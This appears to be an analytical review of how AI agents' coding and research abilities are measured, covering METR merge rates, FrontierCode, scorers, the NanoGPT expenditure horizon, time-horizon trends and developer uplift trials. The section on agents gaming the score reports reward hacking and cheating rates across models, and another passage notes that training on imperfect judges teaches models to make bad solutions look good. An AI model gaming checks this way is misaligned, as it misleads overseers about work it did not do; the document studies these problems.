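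The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a bolder conclusion from the same five points, that the models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a gently rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. It left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the other four, and measured how well it predicted the missing one. The flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the rising line (0.0129).

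That is too much to infer from five points. A flat line can predict better than a sloping one even when there is a real upward trend, because a sloping line fitted to four noisy points may miss the fifth badly. GPT-5's low acceptance rate also pulls down the later part of the graph. But the exercise does show that there is little evidence for any particular rate of improvement in mergeable code. According to the post, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5.

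### A stricter test for newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is FrontierCode, whose designers cite METR's work as part of the case for it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for the projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Every task has a list of criteria. Some are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them, and the rest cover matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score for the criteria they meet. Programs check some of the criteria, and an AI model judges others.

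In one task, the agent has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there. One of the task's blockers covers this problem, which a test of the program's output would miss.

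Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 45.5%, on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which was released in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria. Its lead over Kimi K3 is almost 28 points, up from about 10 on version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the earlier version, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

These scores are not merge rates. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that Cognition separately reports the share of patches that clear every blocker. That share must be at least as high as the score, since a patch can clear every blocker and still lose marks for style. FrontierCode also has no human baseline like METR's 68%. In four fifths of the new tasks, the designers' reference solution differs from the one the project merged, partly because their audits kept finding cases that the original solutions had overlooked. Some human code that maintainers had accepted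 might therefore fail. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people judge coding agents, since it sells one, Devin. But its results suggest that the best models of late 2026 still often fall short of what a careful maintainer would want, at least on hard tasks and at the first attempt.

### What happens with feedback

The agents had only one attempt and no reviewer's comments, so METR says that its results do not show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Unlike in normal review, the reviewers were looking at old issues and did not have the automated checks that run on each pull request, although METR told them that the patches had passed the tests. METR adds that maintainers' standards could change as agents write and review more of the code.

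Agents look much better in records from live projects, which include the effect of feedback. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' pull requests to speed up code, compared with 65% of humans'. However, people choose which jobs to give an agent and can correct its work before they merge it. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), earlier research found that most pull requests from Claude Code get merged, but that humans revise nearly half of those first.

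Live projects may also merge code with much less scrutiny than METR's maintainers applied. In the study of code optimisation, the median time to merge was about two minutes for agents' merged pull requests, compared with more than two and a half hours for humans'. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that most AI-generated pull requests get no human review. A high merge rate may therefore mean only that the person who ran the agent trusted it.

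Later fixes give some idea of whether that trust was justified. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 human ones from the same popular projects over the same period. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, the figure for agents would be about 15%. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the same agent. The comparison does not adjust for which work people choose to give agents, but it suggests that merged AI code is usually good enough to leave alone and somewhat less reliable than human code.

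## What changes when a task does not come with its own score?

RE-Bench provides a feedback function, a scoring script that the AI can run while it works. SWE-bench has none, though the agent can still get some feedback by running the project's existing tests and writing new ones. Outside these benchmarks, a programmer gets a reviewer's comments after finishing a draft, and a researcher deciding which idea to pursue next may get no feedback for months.

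Forecasters care whether a task has a feedback function because it usually helps an agent more than it helps a person. A failed attempt can take up a person's whole day, while an agent can make many attempts at once, using only computing power. In METR's original RE-Bench experiments, agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the human experts. It hardly matters if most of those attempts are bad, as long as something can identify the good one.

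### How much a scorer is worth

Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task at each attempt. It makes eight independent attempts and can submit only one of them. All eight fail with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%. With a perfect scorer, the agent finds a correct solution whenever it has produced one, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%

Without a scorer, the agent has to pick one of the eight attempts at random, so its chance of success is 20%, the same as if it had made only one attempt.

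Most real work falls somewhere between these cases, since a colleague or another AI model can give an opinion. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good solutions and 20% of bad ones. The agent produces four bad solutions for every good one, so each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of being good and accepted, and a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance of being bad and accepted. Half of the accepted solutions are therefore bad. The judge accepts at least one of the eight attempts about 95% of the time, so an agent that submits one of the accepted solutions succeeds about 48% of the time.

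The table also includes a better judge, which accepts 95% of good solutions and 5% of bad ones. If a judge rejects every attempt, the agent submits one at random.

| How the agent chooses | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Judge that is right 80% of the time | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Judge that is right 95% of the time | 20% | 73% | 82% |
| Perfect scorer | 20% | 83% | 99% |

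An agent with a perfect scorer can make up for a lack of skill by trying more often, but with the weaker judge its success rate can't exceed 50% however many attempts it makes, because half of what the judge accepts is wrong. Cheap computing power therefore helps an agent more on a benchmark with a feedback function than on many real tasks.

The example exaggerates the benefit in one respect, because an agent's attempts are not really independent. GPT-5's results near its time horizon showed that an agent may fail the same task every time. An agent that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others gains nothing from a scorer. But the example also leaves out that, on a task like those in RE-Bench, an agent can keep its best version so far and try to improve it rather than starting over. It can only do this if it can tell which version is best.

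### RE-Bench in 2024 and optimisation tasks in 2026

RE-Bench, released by METR in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on its seven tasks, called environments. With two hours for each environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total across several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

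Some of the agents' early lead probably came from the time people need to read the instructions and get to know the code. But the agents also gained much less from extra time than people did. METR later explained this pattern with a simple model based on apple picking. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, they collect those quickly and then have little left to do. People are slower but can find other kinds, so they overtake the agents when the time budget is large. This would also explain why running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain.

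Those results are now out of date. Run logs show Claude Opus 4.6 with a pass rate of 97%, which leaves RE-Bench little room to separate newer models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concludes that agents finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify. Its examples are optimisation, finding security flaws and rebuilding existing programs. The agents were significantly weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people who had tried the same coding and optimisation tasks.

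The strongest models were still improving on verifiable tasks. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. It based this judgement mainly on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

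### The expenditure horizon

RE-Bench's poor starting solutions leave a lot to improve, whereas experts have already spent years working on the methods that leading AI companies use. METR pointed out in July 2026 that the problems in AI research benchmarks often do not reflect work at the frontier. An agent might do well on a textbook problem but be unable to improve an algorithm that is already heavily optimised.

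METR therefore proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon and tried it on the full NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error on eight graphics chips. Training took about 45 minutes when the contest began in May 2024 and less than two minutes by April 2026, after 82 records. METR estimates that people had put about 1,650 hours of work into the contest, worth around $250,000.

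The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is the better value only below that budget. To find it, METR needed one curve for people and another for each agent.

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 24 hours on each, and the six together made training 9.8% faster, which is roughly 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and settled on about 16 hours for a 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded up to $2,500.

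METR ran six models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, and had them try to improve on its training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its experiments, and could score its intermediate solutions as often as it liked. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, about $3,300, and ended with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about $2,300 and ended with a speedup of about 1%. At the assumed rate, people would have achieved a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

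The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final solutions. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest is partly selecting for luck. When improvements are small, scores can therefore be unreliable even if the scorer works as intended. METR had told the agents to confirm promising solutions with eight runs, but the raw scores still overstated their progress.

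The contest's maintainer then reviewed the two best agents' changes and thought roughly 70% of the ideas would be mergeable. These ideas accounted for about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, mostly by adjusting a few settings. Human contributors more often changed the design of the model or the system in ways that might help elsewhere. One contributor told METR in an interview that progress was limited by ideas rather than compute.

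The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup was inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the largest speedup much. AI agents set some of the earlier records, which may have left fewer improvements that agents can find.

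METR concluded that agents working alone had so far had little effect on progress in the speedrun. That finding doesn't settle how much agents help people, because a person can use an agent to test ideas the agent would never have had. The models have also improved since. But the speedrun is a favourable case for agents, because everyone agrees on the goal and a test run takes less than two minutes. METR notes that the benefits of some changes to how companies train their largest models may only appear after millions of dollars of computing. An agent can't make hundreds of attempts at that price.

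### When agents game the score

When an agent can see its score, it can also resort to reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the work. The perfect scorer in the worked example would never accept such a solution, but real scorers sometimes do. The more attempts an agent makes, the more chances it has to find a loophole.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each agent cheated over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon, a newer Google model, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

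These rates come from Gray Swan's own scenarios, so a forecaster can't subtract them from the scores on another benchmark. But cheating can also change capability scores a great deal. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models had solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the measured tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still cheated on some of the tasks they passed. Earlier audits of cybersecurity results had found far lower rates, including 0.3% in one by the US standards agency NIST, so how much cheating researchers find may depend a lot on how closely they look.

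Runs in which the agent cheated are hard to score. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task properly but found a shortcut first. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. The model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

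Cheating also makes trends harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out a few months after GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two sets of tests differ, but if OpenAI greatly reduced cheating between these models, a benchmark that counted cheated passes would understate the improvement, because more of the older model's score would come from cheating.

### What happened on tasks that need judgement

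A supplied score is useful largely because someone has already decided what to measure. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, but on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread detailed instructions on difficult tasks.

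METR's November update included tasks that test this kind of judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same update gives time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

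Designing an evaluation is a good example of research without a score. The designer must find an important open question, devise a task that would answer it, and foresee how a model might pass for the wrong reason. A program could check whether the evaluation runs, but that would miss most of what makes it useful. METR's researchers are well placed to judge because they design evaluations for a living. But they may also be a demanding audience, and many ideas from good human researchers turn out not to be useful either. The finding is better evidence of whether METR could hand over this part of its work than of how far the models are from an average researcher.

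According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design could clear the bar without being useful. A design might, for instance, be competent but not something METR needed. A forecaster who counted only useful designs would miss the considerable progress that the ratings suggest.

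The philosophical task matters for a different reason, which is that the model is the judge. If models are poor at telling good arguments from bad ones, they can't easily pick the best of their own attempts at conceptual work, which puts them closer to the 48% in the worked example than to the 83%. METR (2026) had already included a test of conceptual reasoning, based on a collection of rated arguments, in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, alongside the low-budget speedrun.

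### Why training favours work that a program can check

This is partly explained by how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones. This requires a huge number of scores, so each one has to be quick and easy to produce. In programming and mathematics, a program can often do the scoring by running tests or checking an answer. If the task is to choose a research direction, it may take years to score the choice, and even then it may be unclear whether a good result came from good judgment or luck.

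Companies can use human or AI judges instead, but the model then trains on the judge's mistakes too. With the weaker judge in the worked example, half of the attempts that earn a reward are bad. Training on those rewards still helps somewhat, because the judge accepts good solutions more often than bad ones. But it also teaches the model to make bad solutions look good to that judge. As the model gets better at this, the judge's error rate may rise.

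Some evidence suggests that the method has sped up progress unevenly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gave models no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. But there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so the test could easily have missed a change.

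Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Training has the same bias, so models may be improving fastest on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. If so, the benchmark trend would overstate how fast they are improving at other work.

### The case that these skills carry over

Work without a score still contains many parts that a program can check. A researcher with a new idea has to write code, run experiments and find out why they crashed. An agent that does these things well produces better attempts, even if its judgement hasn't improved. In the worked example, increasing the agent's chance of success at each attempt from 20% to 40% raises its success rate with the weaker judge from 48% to about 72%. That gain is almost as large as the gain from switching to the much better judge. So training on checkable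 tasks could make agents considerably more useful on other tasks without teaching them much about research taste.

The results on judgement tasks also suggest that some skill carries over. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, such as designing evaluations, as well as on those that are easy to score. This is evidence against the view that progress has been confined to work with automatic checks. It doesn't show that training on code caused the improvement, because companies also train models on human preferences and much else.

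Pass-or-fail grading can hide gradual progress. One researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment in which two AI debaters reveal parts of a handwritten digit to a judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts substantially reproduced the experiment.

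The early attempts were too poor for an automatic check to distinguish between them. In 2023, people might have concluded that nobody could train a model on such a task. Once models produced partly correct versions, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. Some work that now seems impossible to score may also become easier to score once models get close enough that their remaining faults are specific. But this is only one task, which involved a lot of coding and had a published answer, and nobody can write a similar list of requirements for correctly choosing what to study next.

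Models may also get better at supplying their own feedback. GPT-5.5 made the change that the speedrun's maintainer liked best after checking its own training logs to see how long each step took. Nobody had given it a score for that part of the program. Software agents can similarly create their own feedback by writing tests before they start, and in FrontierCode an AI model already judges some of the criteria that a program can't check. If agents learn to supply their own feedback reliably, the lack of a supplied score will matter much less. The AI 2027 forecast lists working without supplied feedback among the gaps between good RE-Bench scores and a superhuman coder.

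Evidence that models can judge open-ended work is mixed so far. When METR used an AI model to estimate how much effort had gone into the speedrun records, its total for the six records with human estimates was about 37% too low. One of these was a small change that had taken the contributor 40 hours of reading and experiments, but the model estimated about 7 hours. The model was given the finished code but not the failed ideas behind it. A model that judges research from the final product may have the same difficulty.

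METR's Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Forecasters have years of data on how fast models improve at tasks with a score, but only a few expert ratings for other tasks, and the experts' standards may change as the models do.

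## Do measured time horizons hold for longer and messier work?

In March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. If ordinary professional work follows the same trend, AI systems will soon take on projects that take people weeks. But METR's tasks are tidier than most professional work and few of them are long, so METR and several outside researchers have checked whether the trend holds on other tasks.

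### The shortage of long tasks

METR uses "long task" to mean one that people can't easily divide up. On its results page, METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could solve them at once. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, because each repair may expose another fault that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

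Timing people on such tasks is expensive, since several experts may each have to spend days on one. In January 2026, METR enlarged its original set of 170 tasks to 228, partly to add longer ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* notes that the two releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks in the larger set that METR rates at eight hours or more. Only five of those ratings come from timing people, and the rest are mostly estimates. When it released the larger set, METR (2026) acknowledged that the newest models already succeeded at most of the tasks. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

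Running the agents more times on each task does little to offset the shortage of long tasks, because a model tends to solve a given task every time or never. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted by the usual curve if runs were independent. A sixth run of the same long task therefore adds much less information than a new long task would.

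The November update includes longer tasks, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates too. Errors in these estimates could distort the trend, since only the newest models solve many of the long tasks. If the estimates for long tasks were twice too high, the newest models' horizons would be up to twice too long, while older models' horizons would hardly change because those models fail nearly all of the long tasks. A rise from one hour to 27 over 20 months is about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. If the final horizon were really half as long, it would be one every 5.3 months. This is only an illustration, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, and the estimates could just as well be too low.

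### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Apart from the automatic scoring, Kwa and colleagues list several ways in which their original tasks are easier than real work. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it seldom has to manage a limited resource. A single mistake rarely causes it to fail, and its environment mostly changes only when the agent acts. To test how much such features matter, the researchers defined 16 messiness factors and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for every factor that applied. The tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. On the same scale, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

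Agents did worse on messy tasks than task length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by roughly 8.1%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

Messiness can shorten a horizon considerably. The invented agent has a horizon of 4 hours and an 80% chance of success on 48-minute tasks. If messiness has the same effect at every task length, the agent's success rate would be about a third lower on tasks that are four points messier. To succeed on half of those, it would need tasks short enough that it would otherwise succeed 74% of the time. Such tasks take a person about 72 minutes, so the four extra points would cut the agent's horizon by more than two thirds.

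However, success rates improved at about the same pace on messy and tidy tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 in both groups, with no sign of a plateau in the messier one. This suggests a constant gap, in which messiness divides the time horizon by about the same number for old and new models. If models were improving more slowly on messy work, that number would grow with each generation.

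But this test could easily have missed the kind of growing gap that matters most to forecasters. Even the messier group contained nothing as messy as writing a research paper. A program scored every task in both groups, so the comparison could not show whether models improve more slowly on work that a program cannot score. The results also come from models from 2023 and 2024. If more recent training on checkable tasks has helped mainly with tidy work, a gap could have opened since then. Kwa and colleagues say their experiments could detect large differences in trend but do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

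The researchers also had people read records of the agents' work, which gives some idea of what had improved. In 12 of 31 failed runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer model o1. Recovering from mistakes is useful in almost any messy project, so this improvement probably carries over. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. Agents still struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to.

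### A faster trend on SWE-bench

Kwa and colleagues also calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' estimates of how long its tasks take. The horizons again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

The researchers think the more likely explanation for this is that the time estimates are further off for some tasks than for others, though models might instead have been improving faster on real code than on METR's tasks. When METR timed people on some of the tasks, the estimates were furthest off for the easiest ones. The horizons of weak models depend mostly on easy tasks, so those horizons come out too short.

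Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model can do tasks that really take 20 minutes, and a model released a year later can do tasks that take an hour. The horizon has tripled, so its doubling time is 230 days. If the developers had guessed 5 minutes for the 20-minute tasks but were right about the longer ones, the horizon would seem to have grown twelvefold, with a doubling time of 102 days. An error that changed all the task times by the same factor would not have affected the doubling time.

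The SWE-bench result is therefore better evidence that growth was exponential than that it was unusually fast. Both doubling times also come from only about a year of releases, so one or two models could change either considerably.

### Whose time counts as human time?

METR's human times come mostly from newcomers. A programmer who maintains a piece of software may recognise a bug from earlier ones, and know which file to open and whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its main tasks to need little of this knowledge.

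To test how much familiarity with the code matters, Kwa and colleagues took five issues from METR's own private code that its staff had fixed as part of their work. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the regular maintainers had. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did worse on the same issues than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were compatible with the contractors' times. A time horizon therefore seems to correspond better to a skilled newcomer's work than to an experienced colleague's.

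Suppose a company's own engineer can do a job in three hours, and the company wants to know whether an agent with a 27-hour horizon could do it. The table assumes that this agent's success rate falls with task length as steeply as the invented agent's does.

| Whose time sets the length of the job | Length | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| The company's engineer | 3 hours | 87% |
| A contractor who takes 5 times as long | 15 hours | 62% |
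| A contractor who takes 18 times as long | 54 hours | 35% |

If the company estimates the job by its engineer's time, the job looks well within the agent's ability, but the agent might fail more often than it succeeds if the contractor's time is the right measure. For the same reason, work that takes a contractor 27 hours in unfamiliar code might take a maintainer only 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

Five issues from one organisation are too few to establish a general ratio. The ratio is probably smaller for isolated jobs and larger for old systems with poor documentation. It might also shrink as horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees often start producing useful work after about that long. An AI that could handle a month-long task might therefore acquire the background knowledge by itself. However, some jobs take much longer to learn, and an agent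 would also need access to the conversations and records from which employees learn them.

The choice of people affects the horizon in other ways too. METR's contractors are highly skilled, and METR offered bonuses to those who finished faster, both of which make tasks look shorter. People in the RE-Bench experiments could also use AI assistance. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, uses a language model to estimate how long the tasks would take a median AI researcher without AI help. It notes that people with AI help would finish sooner, so the same AI system would get a shorter horizon on METR's scale. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fitted METR's curve to a collection of mathematical programming problems, also treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the human baseline and the family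 of tasks. Interpreting a horizon of 27 hours therefore requires knowing who the people were and what work they did.

### Why a tenfold gain can be a small step

In their October 2026 study, Fithian and Nguyen replaced METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a curve, shared by all 26 AI systems, that could be steep in some places and flat in others. Both versions of their curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures of accuracy they used.

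The new curve is close to straight except for the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can take a model from failing most tasks in this range to passing most of them, raising its horizon from a few minutes to almost half an hour. The next tenfold gain requires much more progress. The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of them fall outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

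Part of the growth in the early horizons therefore reflects the scale more than the models, but the overall trend holds. The reanalysis also gives each AI an ability score based on all its results, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. When Fithian and Nguyen rescaled these scores and plotted them against release dates, the graph was almost identical to METR's. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they assume that the tasks represent real work and do not test this assumption.

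The finding matters more for extrapolating horizons than for describing past ones. METR has almost no measured times above 30 hours, so nobody knows how quickly tasks get harder for AI beyond that length. If difficulty stays flat between a week's work and a month's, modest progress could produce a very large increase in horizons. If it rises steeply, horizons could grow slowly even while models keep improving at the same pace. Fithian and Nguyen warn that a check based on the straight-line curve would not detect the difference.

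### The rate and the level

The second recent reanalysis concerns how long the tasks take humans. METR treats a task's length as exactly known, even if only one or two people succeeded at it, and ignores failed attempts. If one engineer finishes in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler refitted the data with these uncertainties included. Allowing for failed attempts increased the estimated task lengths and raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times also have a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could really be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

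The doubling time stayed within 10% throughout, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they should compared with the easy ones, and the true growth is faster than METR's figures suggest. To settle this, METR would have to release more data about who attempted which tasks.

In March, METR (2026) reported another error, in how it fitted its curves. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the current rate. This hardly affects the trend, but METR says its results are becoming more sensitive to choices about how to fit the curves.

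The 80% horizon isn't much of an independent check. In the original data it doubled every 213 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon, but both come from the same fitted curve, which has too few parameters to fit them separately. METR explains that doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the whole curve less steep. Someone who needs a reliable agent should therefore be wary of the 80% figure and check how often the model succeeds on the shorter tasks.

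An error in the growth rate of time horizons would distort a long-range forecast much more than an error in their current level. Extrapolating from o1, Kwa and colleagues calculate that models would reach a one-month horizon 0.6 years later if o1's horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

Although the growth rate is well measured, it has changed over time. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 results, estimated that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing power that companies use. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's figure for the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still equivalent to tenfold growth a year. Past results are also consistent with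 very different futures. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible trends to the same data and found that all four fit about equally well but diverged sharply beyond the period the data covered.

The evidence for how fast time horizons grow is strongest for self-contained programming and machine-learning tasks that take people up to about a day and that a program can check. Horizons on these tasks have clearly been growing exponentially. The doubling time is much less uncertain than any one model's horizon, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For somewhat messier tasks of the same kind, results from 2023 and 2024 suggest a similar growth rate from a lower starting point. For tasks longer than about a day, both the horizons and their growth rate depend heavily on estimates of how long people would take.

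Evidence from other fields is harder to interpret. METR found similar exponential trends in several of them, though it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Transformer's critique of METR argues that these trends share many of the same weaknesses, because annotators guessed many of the human completion times, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. If so, agreement between fields is less reassuring, because the same errors could affect every trend.

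METR's tests don't establish how long time horizons are, or how fast they are growing, for work that depends on long familiarity with a project or on judgement that a program can't score. Horizons for such work are probably a good deal shorter than the headline figure. The contractor comparison and the messiness scores both suggest this, and Naam puts horizons for work inside AI companies far below those extrapolated from METR's results. A comparison at a single date can't show whether these horizons are also growing more slowly, which would require results from successive generations of models on such work.

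## How do AI agents do on the work people actually give them?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster on their own open-source projects. The 16 developers had worked on these projects for an average of about five years. They supplied 246 tasks they would have done anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

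When developers could use AI, their tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet then led METR's time-horizon measurements, so a forecaster with only the benchmark results would probably have predicted a speed-up too. METR found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their code so well that they could often make a change sooner than they could explain it to an assistant. The projects were large and complicated, and the assistant lacked much of the unwritten knowledge of how things were done there. Developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions but still had to read the rest.

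METR then started a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) released the results in February, and they pointed towards a speed-up. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

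METR doubts these estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Randomisation can't correct for this, since it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of only about 8%.

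METR also paid much less per hour in the second trial than in the first, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once and did something else in the meantime, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates and decided to redesign the experiment. The bias gets worse as the tools improve, because developers give up more by agreeing to work without them.

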